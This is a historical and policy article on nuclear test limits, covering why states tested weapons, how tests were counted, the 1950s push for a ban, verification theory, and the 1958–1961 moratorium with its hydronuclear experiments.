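# Nuclear test bans as limits on weapons development

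## What a nuclear test is for

A nuclear test is a nuclear explosion that a government sets off, outside war, to learn how a weapon behaves or what it does to its surroundings. The first took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and at least eight states have carried out more than 2,000 in all. From 1958, governments tried to slow the nuclear arms race by restricting tests instead of the weapons themselves. They began with a voluntary halt, then signed treaties in 1963, 1974 and 1976. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. Since 2023, advocates of a cap on AI training runs (the computations that produce AI models from data) have cited these limits as a precedent.

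Restricting nuclear tests slows weapons development only if designers need to test. Whether they do depends on what they are trying to build and how much their predecessors have already tested.

### Fission, fusion and yield

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and in a large enough mass of material this chain reaction grows into an explosion. Atomic Archive's *Designs of Two Bombs* explains that the material has to come together very fast, or the first heat of the reaction blows the fuel apart before most of it has reacted.

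A fusion weapon (also called a thermonuclear weapon or hydrogen bomb) gets part of its energy from joining light nuclei, such as those of hydrogen isotopes. Fusion needs extreme heat and pressure, which a fission explosion supplies. The weapon therefore has a fission stage, called the primary, that sets off a second stage, called the secondary.

The yield of a weapon is the total energy its explosion releases, expressed as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. One ton of TNT is defined as a billion calories; a kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. The official US record, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), lists the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb at 21. The largest US test, Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954, reached 15 megatons, a thousand times the Hiroshima yield. At the low end, the same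 record lists a 1955 experiment with a nuclear yield equal to 36 grams of TNT.

Yield figures are less certain than they look. At the Trinity test in July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper, watched how far the blast carried them and estimated 10 kilotons, which *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) puts at about 40% of the modern value. The official figure is 21 kilotons. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) reports 24.8 kilotons, plus or minus 2, from new measurements of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made out of desert sand. The same paper tentatively traces the official number to a 1960s reassessment that used data from tests at Bikini. A treaty that limits yield has to allow for error, since specialists with samples in hand can still revise a yield after 75 years, and each side must judge the other's explosions largely from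 a distance.

### The purposes of testing

The U.S. Department of Energy has assigned a primary purpose to each of the 1,149 US nuclear detonations from 1945 to 1992. It classes 890 as "weapons related", meaning that they were intended to produce data on nuclear devices. Another 100 measured weapons effects, 88 were safety experiments, and 28 were joint tests with the United Kingdom. Civil engineering accounted for 36, and research into detecting underground explosions for the other 7. Many detonations had more than one purpose, so the split is rough, but most were plainly for weapons development.

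According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), only a small fraction of the warhead designs that the United States tested were identical to designs that entered its stockpile. The rest were intermediate steps or ideas that the armed services did not adopt. Yields, and yield for a given weight, rose quickly for about twenty years. Progress then levelled off in the 1970s and early 1980s as the designs that the services wanted approached physical limits. A test ban in 1958 would therefore have prevented much more development than one in 1985.

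Effects tests instead measure what an explosion does to equipment. In the Baker test of July 1946, the United States exploded a 21-kiloton device underwater at Bikini among target ships. Some later effects tests were more elaborate. In Diamond Sculls, a tunnel test in Nevada in 1972, radiation travelled 2,000 feet down a tapered pipe to chambers 27 feet across. Doors in the pipe then snapped shut to protect the irradiated experiments from flying debris.

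Safety experiments aimed to produce no nuclear explosion. A warhead contains conventional high explosive, which a crash or fire might set off at one point. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the US criterion is that such a detonation must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT. In the experiments of 1955 to 1957, the nuclear yield ranged from zero to 500 tons of TNT. Much of the remaining protection against accidental detonation comes from the weapon's electrical system, which engineers can test without a nuclear explosion.

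The United States rarely tested weapons from its stockpile. It settled into one stockpile test a year only in the last decade of testing, and all but two of these tests used newly built weapons. The academy's committee therefore regards them as checks on production that could not detect the effects of ageing. There were also far too few tests to measure reliability statistically, and inspections of the weapons provided that measure instead.

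The need for tests in repairing weapons is more contested. NTI's *Nuclear Testing* reports that the Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* lists confirming faults in fielded weapons and certifying the fixes among the purposes of past tests. In the 1980s, opponents of a test ban cited such cases to argue that a stockpile would decay without tests. The academy's committee answers that nearly all the faults either could be corrected without a nuclear test or came from designs that had gone through too few tests during development. That reply weakens the case for testing old weapons, but it also implies that a state takes a real risk if it deploys a new design without enough tests.

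The official list does not include signalling, though governments plainly had it in mind. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing* describes tests as both a show of power and a source of data, and the two are hard to separate after the fact. Pakistan held its first tests in May 1998, about two weeks after a round of Indian tests and in open response to them. US preparation estimates differ for the two purposes. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US warhead programme, expects to need 24 to 36 months to prepare an instrumented test of an existing warhead, and up to five years for tests aimed at new capabilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is Nuclear Testing?* reports that the agency could stage a simple test for "political purposes" in 6 to 10 months if the president suspended regulatory requirements. Most of the preparation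 time for an instrumented test is therefore spent on arranging to collect data and complying with regulations.

### Why some designs needed a test and others did not

The two bombs of August 1945 show that the need for a full-scale test depends on the design. The Hiroshima bomb was a gun type, which fired one piece of uranium into another. No bomb of this type had been detonated before. Field tests of a prototype, without a nuclear explosion, had eased doubts about it, according to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*, and officials judged a full-scale test unnecessary. The plutonium bomb used implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the core. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed both bombs, were not sure that implosion would work, so they tested it first at Trinity. The Nagasaki bomb was a version of the Trinity device made ready for delivery,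 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*.

The gun-type bomb is a slightly weaker example than it seems of a weapon that needed no test. The history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, lists simplicity as only one of the reasons it was not tested. Enriched uranium was scarce, so a test would have used up material the project could hardly spare. The success at Trinity also suggested to the physicists that the easier design would work too. Even so, a state with enough enriched uranium can build a crude bomb without breaking any limit on testing, and a test ban can at most hold it to designs of about that level.

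Designers could not rely on calculation alone for more ambitious weapons. Inside an exploding weapon, matter passes in roughly a millionth of a second through temperatures and pressures that no laboratory of the 1940s or 1950s could reproduce. Designers therefore lacked good measurements of how their materials behave under those conditions, and their computers could not simulate the process in detail. They estimated how a device would perform, fired it, compared the result with the estimate, and corrected both the design and the calculation.

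The early US fusion programme shows the pace of this work. Its first thermonuclear test explosion, George, yielded 225 kilotons in May 1951. Mike, an experimental device, reached 10.4 megatons in the autumn of 1952, but the United States did not drop a thermonuclear weapon from an aircraft until the Cherokee test in May 1956. George was the 14th US test and Cherokee the 70th, which gives some idea of how often designers could check their work, although not all the tests in between served the fusion programme.

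Designers still needed calculation, because no programme could test a weapon under every condition that the military specified. They used computer codes, which the National Academy of Sciences calls often primitive by modern standards, to fill in the conditions between tests and to reach somewhat beyond them. Such calculations are most reliable close to designs and conditions that have already been tested. Simulation has since improved a great deal, but the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) judges that, under a test ban, a state can still deploy with confidence only weapons within the range of its previously tested designs. If that is right, a ban most restricts states that want to move beyond their own test record, while a state with a long record can keep and adapt a large arsenal.

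### Where tests took place

Treaties distinguish four testing environments. In the atmosphere, the United States exploded devices on the ground, on towers and barges, suspended from balloons, and dropped from aircraft. This was the simplest way to test, but the radioactive fallout made testing a political issue in the 1950s. For tests in space, rockets carried devices to very high altitudes. The U.S. Department of Energy classifies high-altitude tests, such as the 1962 Fishbowl series over the Pacific, as atmospheric. Underwater tests were rare. The United States held five, and the deepest in the 1950s was at 2,000 feet.

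In an underground test, the device sits in a tunnel or at the bottom of a drilled shaft. Very little radioactivity escapes if the rock and the plug sealing the opening contain the explosion, but a good deal can if it vents to the surface. The explosion shakes the ground in a way that depends on its yield, and instruments far away can detect the shaking. About four in five US tests (839 of 1,054) were underground, as were about three in four worldwide.

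### How many tests, and why the lists differ

The table below gives the count from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025). Its US "atmospheric" figure includes the five underwater tests.

| Country | Atmospheric | Underground | Total | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 | 1945 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | 715 | 1949 | 1990 |
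| United Kingdom | 21 | 24 | 45 | 1952 | 1991 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | 1960 | 1996 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | 1964 | 1996 |
| India | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1998 | 1998 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |
| Total | 528 | 1,528 | 2,056 | | |

Other lists give different totals, mostly because they count tests differently. The official US total is 1,054 because it includes 24 underground tests held jointly with Britain, which the Arms Control Association credits to Britain. Adding 1,054 to a British total of 45 therefore counts those 24 twice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) lists 1,032 for the United States, which may be the Arms Control Association's 1,030 plus the two bombs dropped on Japan.

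The difference between a test and a detonation causes more confusion. Under the 1974 treaty, several underground explosions count as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second and within a circle 2 kilometres across. By that rule, 63 of the 1,054 US tests contained more than one explosion, bringing the total to 1,149 detonations. Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026) reports that the last Soviet test, on 24 October 1990, consisted of eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons. Pakistan set off five devices at once on 28 May 1998 and a sixth on 30 May. The Arms Control Association counts these as two tests, while Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology* counts six.

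The remaining uncertainty in test counts comes from secrecy and from doubt about whether a test took place. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States nuclear tests, July 1945--December 1991*, an edition of the official US list from before testing ended, left out some underground tests that were still classified. The Vela incident, named after the US satellite that recorded a flash, was a suspected nuclear explosion in 1979. Many independent experts think it was a test, but neither the American nor the worldwide count includes it because no government or intergovernmental body has officially declared it one.

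### The four limits

States adopted four successive limits on nuclear testing between 1958 and 1996. The first was a moratorium, a halt that no treaty required. The second was the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT), which US documents usually call the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The third was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) with its companion, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET), which covers explosions for civil engineering. The fourth was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. In 2026, nine of those ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

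| Limit | Dates | What it forbids | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | October 1958 to September 1961 | All nuclear tests, by choice and without a treaty | No; it collapsed in 1961 |
| PTBT | Signed August 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Yes, since October 1963 |
| TTBT and PNET | Signed July 1974 and May 1976 | US and Soviet underground weapon tests, and individual civil explosions, above 150 kilotons | Yes, since December 1990 |
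| CTBT | Open for signature since September 1996 | All nuclear explosions in every environment | No |

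## Why testing became the thing to limit, 1954–1958

For nine years after the first nuclear explosion, governments negotiated over the weapons themselves. The United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in 1946, proposing that an international authority control atomic energy research, materials and equipment. The Soviet Union dismissed the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. By 1954 both countries had large stockpiles, and complete disarmament looked much less likely. Governments then began to negotiate over tests separately, partly because one test had gone badly wrong.

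### Castle Bravo and the fallout debate

The Bravo test of 1 March 1954 released more than twice the energy its designers expected. They had assumed that lithium-7, the more common isotope of lithium, would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added a great deal. Radioactive particles spread over more than 11,000 square kilometres and reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. They also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, and made its 23 crew members ill. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

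On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. He saw it as a first step towards disarmament, and a government could accept it without giving up any weapons.

Officials in Washington had already heard a similar idea. According to the *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), Thomas Murray proposed a moratorium on high-yield tests to President Eisenhower on 5 February 1954, more than three weeks before Bravo. Murray was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that developed US warheads. In April John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, suggested exploring an end to hydrogen-bomb tests, but by 23 June he was recommending against a moratorium. The National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, agreed. The chronology was written in October 1956, about two weeks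 before an election in which Eisenhower's opponent, Adlai Stevenson, campaigned for a test ban, so the White House had a motive to show that it had studied the question. The dates are still evidence that American officials had the idea of limiting tests before fallout made it hard to drop.

The public argument centred on strontium-90, a product of fission that behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on pasture, passes through cows into milk, and lodges in growing bones. Strauss, the AEC's chairman, and the physicist Edward Teller, a leading figure in the hydrogen-bomb programme, argued that the doses Americans received were fairly harmless. Their critics answered that a risk too small to matter to one person could still kill many people when spread over the whole world. Who was right depended largely on whether radiation is safe below some threshold or does harm in proportion to the dose,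 however small. The data of the 1950s could not settle this directly, because the expected extra cancers would be too few to detect among the many that occur anyway. The AEC eventually conceded that even low levels of radiation do harm.

American public support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. The chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries, including 219 Soviet scientists. Soviet scientists measured strontium-90 levels in western Russia about equal to those in the eastern United States.

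The administration took the publicity seriously from early on. The State Department's index to its published papers lists three National Security Council meetings in February and March 1955 on the effects of thermonuclear explosions and what to tell the public about them. In *Memorandum for the President*, Strauss (1956) divided the question of testing into disarmament and fear of fallout. This suited the government, which could answer the fear with dose estimates and postpone a halt to testing until there was a wider disarmament agreement.

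### Separating tests from disarmament

The Soviet Union proposed a test ban at the United Nations on 10 May 1955, as part of a plan to cut conventional forces and eliminate nuclear weapons. Much of the plan followed an earlier British and French proposal. The United States nevertheless rejected any test ban that lacked wider controls, including limits on the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction) and protection against surprise attack. Eisenhower had told reporters that February that he saw nothing to gain from a separate ban on thermonuclear tests.

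In February 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his party's congress that he would accept partial steps, such as an end to thermonuclear tests. American officials had already told a Senate subcommittee that they could not detect every test explosion. This was true of small tests, but it was a much weaker objection to banning the multi-megaton explosions that alarmed the public. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, favoured a test ban as a first step if the Soviet Union accepted inspectors. Others in the administration feared secret Soviet tests and dismissed the idea.

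The American position began to shift in 1957. On 31 May, Stassen told his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee* that he had authority to seek a partial agreement as a first step. The allies had not approved the memorandum, and several objected to it. On 14 June the Soviet Union proposed a two- or three-year moratorium on tests under an international commission with monitoring stations, but without inspectors on the ground. The Western governments answered in August with an offer to suspend tests for up to two years if the Soviet Union also agreed to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

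A halt to the production of fissile material for weapons would have left the larger American stockpile of it in place, and Moscow refused. Tying a test ban to a production halt was reasonable, since a state that stopped testing could still build more bombs of designs it had already proved. It also gave opponents of a test ban a condition they could expect the Soviet Union to reject. While the talks continued, the United States kept preparing to test. On 9 August 1957 Eisenhower approved Hardtack, a large series planned for the Pacific in 1958, according to the *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957). That morning he had told Dulles that he did not want to decide on Hardtack or the negotiations without hearing from Strauss.

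The Soviet Union then announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing on its own, but reserved the right to resume if the other powers continued. It had just finished a test series, and the United States was about to start its own, Hardtack. The halt therefore did little at first to hold back Soviet designers, while every American explosion that summer drew attention to the contrast. According to the list in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, papers that Philip Farley, a department official, prepared for Dulles in 1958 still grouped a test suspension with a cut-off in fissile material production and zones against surprise attack.

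Dulles, however, wanted to be able to act on testing alone. He approved the plans for Hardtack and for underground tests in Nevada, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) records him saying on 17 June that they should not prevent a suspension after the Pacific series. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from another meeting shows Dulles and Strauss looking for ways to divide the problem. Strauss suggested promising that future tests would produce no fallout. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, wanted more time to test weapons below a megaton, and Dulles had told him that an agreement might begin with a system to detect large explosions and deal with the rest later.

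In August 1958, after a conference of experts in Geneva reported on detecting nuclear tests, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year. He made renewal depend partly on progress towards wider arms control, so the link between the two survived in a weaker form. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October, as Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported. Early in 1959 Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to consider a test ban separately from general disarmament, over the objections of the US Defense Department.

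### The case for continued testing

Opponents of a halt to testing argued that the Soviet Union could test in secret and overtake the United States. In June 1957 they added the promise of a "clean bomb". Strauss brought Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills to the White House, where they met Eisenhower for 45 minutes, according to Time. Lawrence directed the University of California's radiation laboratory, and Mills headed its theoretical division. The scientists told the president that further tests would eventually produce weapons without fallout. Eisenhower repeated the claim in public two days later and said the scientists needed four or five more years.

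The idea of a hydrogen bomb with less fallout had a sound physical basis. Most of the dangerous fallout from a hydrogen bomb comes from fission, and in many designs much of that fission takes place in a uranium casing around the fusion fuel. Designers can replace the uranium with lead, which lowers both the fallout and the yield. The Soviet Union did this in its 50-megaton test in 1961, the largest explosion ever set off, which produced limited fallout for its size.

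Even a "clean" hydrogen bomb would produce some fallout, because fusion still needed a fission explosion to start it. Neutrons from fusion also make the surrounding soil and air radioactive, and turn some of the nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which persists for thousands of years. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated in 1958 that carbon-14 alone would cause thousands of casualties for each megaton, assuming that no dose of radiation is safe. Armed forces also had reason to keep the dirtier design, because its uranium casing supplied yield that a clean weapon of the same weight would lack. Developing clean weapons through atmospheric tests would itself have produced more of the fallout they were supposed to prevent.

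The White House had trouble publicly making the broader case for testing. An official paper, *Facts Associated with the Continuance of the Nuclear Weapons Testing Program* (1957), concedes that the need for tests was difficult to explain without classified information. That information included what the next warhead would do, whereas parents could already read about strontium-90 in milk.

Eisenhower had doubts about the purpose of the tests. The *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957) records that on 15 May he asked Strauss whether the reworking of old weapon types had reached the stage of "overrefining". In October the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired a committee of government science advisers, told him that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake. But the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) shows that Eisenhower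 defended Teller and Lawrence as eminent in their field, and asked the AEC's scientists and the others to work out a common view.

Teller's argument about secret tests held up better than his promise of a clean bomb. In December 1958 he complained to Strauss that the American scientists at Geneva had misjudged how well instruments could detect underground tests, according to the *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1958). New seismic data soon gave him some support. He also expected an agreement to put the United States at a serious disadvantage. That much larger claim required secret tests to be both undetectable and useful enough to change the military balance.

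### How testing compared with other limits

Governments could have tried to limit weapons stockpiles, the production of fissile material, or the aircraft and missiles that deliver weapons. The table compares these options with testing under 1958 conditions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | Testing | Stockpiles | Fissile production | Delivery vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility from outside | High for large atmospheric tests, low for small underground ones | Very low | Moderate for plants, low for their output | Low inside a closed country before satellites |
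| Separability from permitted activity | High, except for civil explosions | High for an identified warhead | Low where reactors have civilian uses | Low for aircraft, higher for long-range missiles |
| Number of actors | Three | Three | Three making weapons, more with reactors | Many with aircraft, few with long-range missiles |
| Value to designers | High, especially for new designs | Low | Indirect, through the supply of material | Indirect, through limits on size and weight |
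| Ease of reversal | Easy while laboratories and sites stay ready | Slow after real dismantling | Slower, since plants must restart | Slow after destruction |

Tests were easy to see largely because states held most of them in the atmosphere. Between 1951 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 269 atmospheric tests, while only the United States tested underground, 22 times. Stockpiles were easier to hide. A warhead fits inside an ordinary building, and in 1955 American negotiators pointed out how hard it was to account for all the nuclear material that states had already produced.

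After testing, the production of fissile material was the best candidate for a limit. Production plants were large and few, and a cut-off would have directly limited how many bombs a state could build. But the stockpiles were unequal, and each government judged a cut-off by how it would affect the balance. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* finds that American support for a cut-off varied with military estimates of that balance, and that proposals also met powerful opposition at home. A cut-off was harder to obtain than a test ban because it would have restrained the arms race more.

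Bombers and missiles were hard to limit because many aircraft also had civilian or conventional military uses, and the West could not reliably count Soviet forces from outside. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange military blueprints and allow each other to photograph their territory from the air, but the Soviet Union did not accept it.

A test halt was also easier to accept because it was easy to reverse. Governments could stop for a year without dismantling anything, then start again if the talks failed. This also made the halt a weak guarantee, because a state could keep its laboratories working and its test sites ready throughout. A test halt was thus the easiest limit to adopt, but another limit would have constrained arsenals more.

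### Monitoring and military secrets

Visibility mattered so much because the alternative was inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom limit arms by agreement when both sides would save money by doing so. In their model, one state may secretly try to build a new weapon while another watches. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in each period. The watching state notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ and learns of a successful one at once. An agreement deters cheating if

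δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the total value the agreement saves the two states. *G* is what the cheating state would gain from the new weapon compared with being punished, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose δ is almost 1, λ is 0.1, *S* is 5 and *k* is 0.5. The agreement then needs a detection probability of at least 22% if *G* is 20, and at least 67% if *G* is 40.

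If intelligence gathered from outside is not enough, inspectors can add to it, but they may also see things that would help their government in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman conclude that an agreement needs enough openness to reassure the watching state, but not so much that this state would rather exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. A 1951 CIA report had described the same difficulty. More thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things, but would also expose more American secrets.

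Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit their argument fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch for years in open dockyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. Other scholars give domestic politics more weight. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which instruments reduce reasonable doubt but political actors decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. Coe and Vaynman reply that sceptics at home stay unconvinced because states refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy them. Both accounts can be true of the same negotiation, so it is hard to tell them apart from the outcome alone.

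Coe and Vaynman mention warhead tests only as one of many things states could restrict, but their condition readily applies to tests. For a large atmospheric explosion, τ is close to 1 even without inspectors, because debris and pressure waves cross borders. For a small underground explosion, τ may be much lower, and inspecting the site of a suspicious tremor could take foreigners into parts of the Soviet Union that the government kept closed.

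The model also implies that a test ban could work with weaker detection than disarmament, for a reason unrelated to visibility. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter less when the other side still has many. A test ban left every existing weapon in place, so one secret test would have gained a state much less than a secret arsenal would in a disarmed world.

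Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley also uses, explain why some technologies create more of this tension than others. They look at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely a technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and close inspection reveals more when the technology is widely integrated. Missiles in fixed silos are fairly easy to distinguish from civilian technology and have few uses. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets.

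Nuclear technology as a whole falls between these examples in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. Its peaceful and military forms are hard to tell apart, but it has few enough uses that states have accepted intensive inspections. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is much easier to identify than the purpose of a reactor or an enrichment plant. The main civilian use planned for such explosions was digging canals or harbours, which engineers were already working on in the late 1950s. Underground, telling explosions from earthquakes was a bigger problem than civilian use. Atmospheric tests were therefore unusually well suited to a treaty, more so than underground tests.

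### What moved the governments

Historians disagree about how much these advantages mattered compared with public pressure, scientific advice and national interest. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) centres on the public controversy over fallout. Toshihiro Higuchi's *Political Fallout* (2020) examines how scientists and the public came to treat fallout as a global environmental danger although its effects were uncertain. Both books explain well why governments singled out explosions when other parts of the arms race were at least as dangerous, but they explain the timing less well, since American policy hardly changed between 1954 and 1956 while public support for a ban was growing.

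Benjamin Greene's study of Eisenhower and his science advisers helps explain the timing. Greene argues that Eisenhower was interested in a ban early on but for years heard mainly from scientists who opposed one. Documents from 1957 support this. Eisenhower deferred to Strauss in August, and Rabi challenged Teller's and Lawrence's advice in October. That month, the Soviet satellite Sputnik also raised the standing of scientists in Washington. With better advice, Eisenhower had experts of his own to set against Strauss's, though the military objections remained.

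Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) extends the argument to the Soviet side by tracing the influence of scientists with contacts abroad. The evidence for 1958 is mixed. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, urged Khrushchev to halt testing that year but failed to persuade him. Soviet leaders do not seem to have shared their scientists' concern about fallout, and diplomacy plausibly explains the timing of the March halt.

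Britain shows the role of national interest most clearly. Although the public favoured a ban, successive governments quietly resisted one until Britain had tested hydrogen bombs and the US Congress had approved closer nuclear cooperation in 1958. France, which had not yet tested a weapon, opposed a ban throughout. Public pressure was probably the main reason testing got onto the agenda, but each government's acceptance of a halt depended more on what its weapons designers still needed.

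Eisenhower's motives are difficult to separate. In a conversation with Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles in 1959, he cited strontium-90 as a reason to stop testing in the atmosphere. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* also records his view that the biggest gain from a treaty would be a working control system that no party could veto.

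## The voluntary halt of 1958–1961 and its collapse

The halt of 1958 rested on public statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They signed no agreement, so they never settled what counted as a test, how long the halt would last or how much notice a government should give before ending it. Even so, there is no good evidence that any of the three tested a weapon between early November 1958 and September 1961.

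### How the halt began

On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for one year from the start of negotiations. The offer would lapse if the Soviet Union resumed testing first. In *Statement by the President*, he said that a suspension was not in itself a measure of disarmament. His advisers had also discussed a nine-month halt, but the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a drawback, which was that the United States would seem to be stopping only until its next series was ready in the middle of 1959. A full year looked better but was still a modest sacrifice, because the last three big Pacific series had come two years apart, in 1954, 1956 and 1958.

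The choice of starting date also gave the laboratories another month. An earlier draft of the offer, in Dulles's *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, would have started the year on 1 October, but the final version started it with the talks on 31 October. All three countries used September and October for last-minute tests, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). On 30 September Edward Teller told the State Department that Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, planned to fire several small devices before the deadline. However, most of the autumn work in Nevada went into safety experiments.

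The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, after the deadline. Khrushchev had accepted 31 October as the date for talks but had not accepted a moratorium, as John Foster, a former director of Livermore, points out in his foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) by William Ogle, who had been a senior scientist in the American test programme. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped as well, and each government refrained because the other did, without a written agreement.

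### An open-ended halt

The one-year American halt was due to end on 31 October 1959. Eisenhower extended it by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the AEC, whose main complaint, Time reported, was that the halt hindered work on compact weapons with less fallout. By December the Geneva talks had produced no treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Christian Herter, now secretary of state, wanted to make no definite promise about underground tests and to think of the halt as continuing "week-to-week".

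On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce its intention first. The moratorium therefore formally expired at the end of the year, though no American test followed. Khrushchev answered on 3 January 1960 with a pledge that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western nations did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. This differed from the American promise, which was only to give notice before testing.

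France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, within six weeks of that pledge. On a strict reading, the pledge now allowed the Soviet Union to resume testing, because a Western nation had tested. It did not resume, but it kept the argument for later use. In March 1961 its negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused Washington and London of dragging out the talks so that their ally could go on testing. After the fourth French explosion, on 25 April, he warned that more French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume its own.

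The negotiators came closest to replacing the halt with a treaty in the spring of 1960. They had narrowed their differences over inspections and hoped that a summit in Paris would settle the rest. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Soviet territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared. The Geneva talks and the halt continued, but the treaty that would have justified the halt became less and less likely.

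### What the laboratories did meanwhile

In his statement of December 1959, Eisenhower also promised that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. Few readers could have known what this included. The fullest account of the work is *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), by Thorn and Westervelt, two senior Los Alamos scientists.

With no tests to prepare, Los Alamos designers went back over the results of the last safety tests, using better methods of calculation. In June 1959 they reported that some warheads in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be safe in an accident after all. The concern applied to four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The armed services restricted how crews handled them, and production of some stopped.

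Los Alamos could not settle the question by calculation, and the halt ruled out the usual test, so in August 1959 it proposed hydronuclear experiments. A hydronuclear experiment releases very little nuclear energy but briefly reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction, although only a few of those at Los Alamos reached one. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wanted assurance that the president understood what he was approving and that the work was consistent with national policy. Eisenhower approved the experiments but limited the nuclear energy released to the equivalent of one pound of high explosive. A message to Bradbury dated 31 December classed the work as "not a nuclear weapon test".

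The first experiment took place underground at Los Alamos on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest nuclear energy release at Los Alamos equaled that of four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, and most were far smaller. By April 1960 the experiments had answered the most urgent safety questions. For one important weapon, the laboratory could specify a safer version that it happened to have fully tested before 1958, and the services could fit this version to existing warheads. In 1966 a bomber carrying weapons of this type crashed at Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in at least one of them detonated without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the modification, but they do not show how they arrived at the figure.

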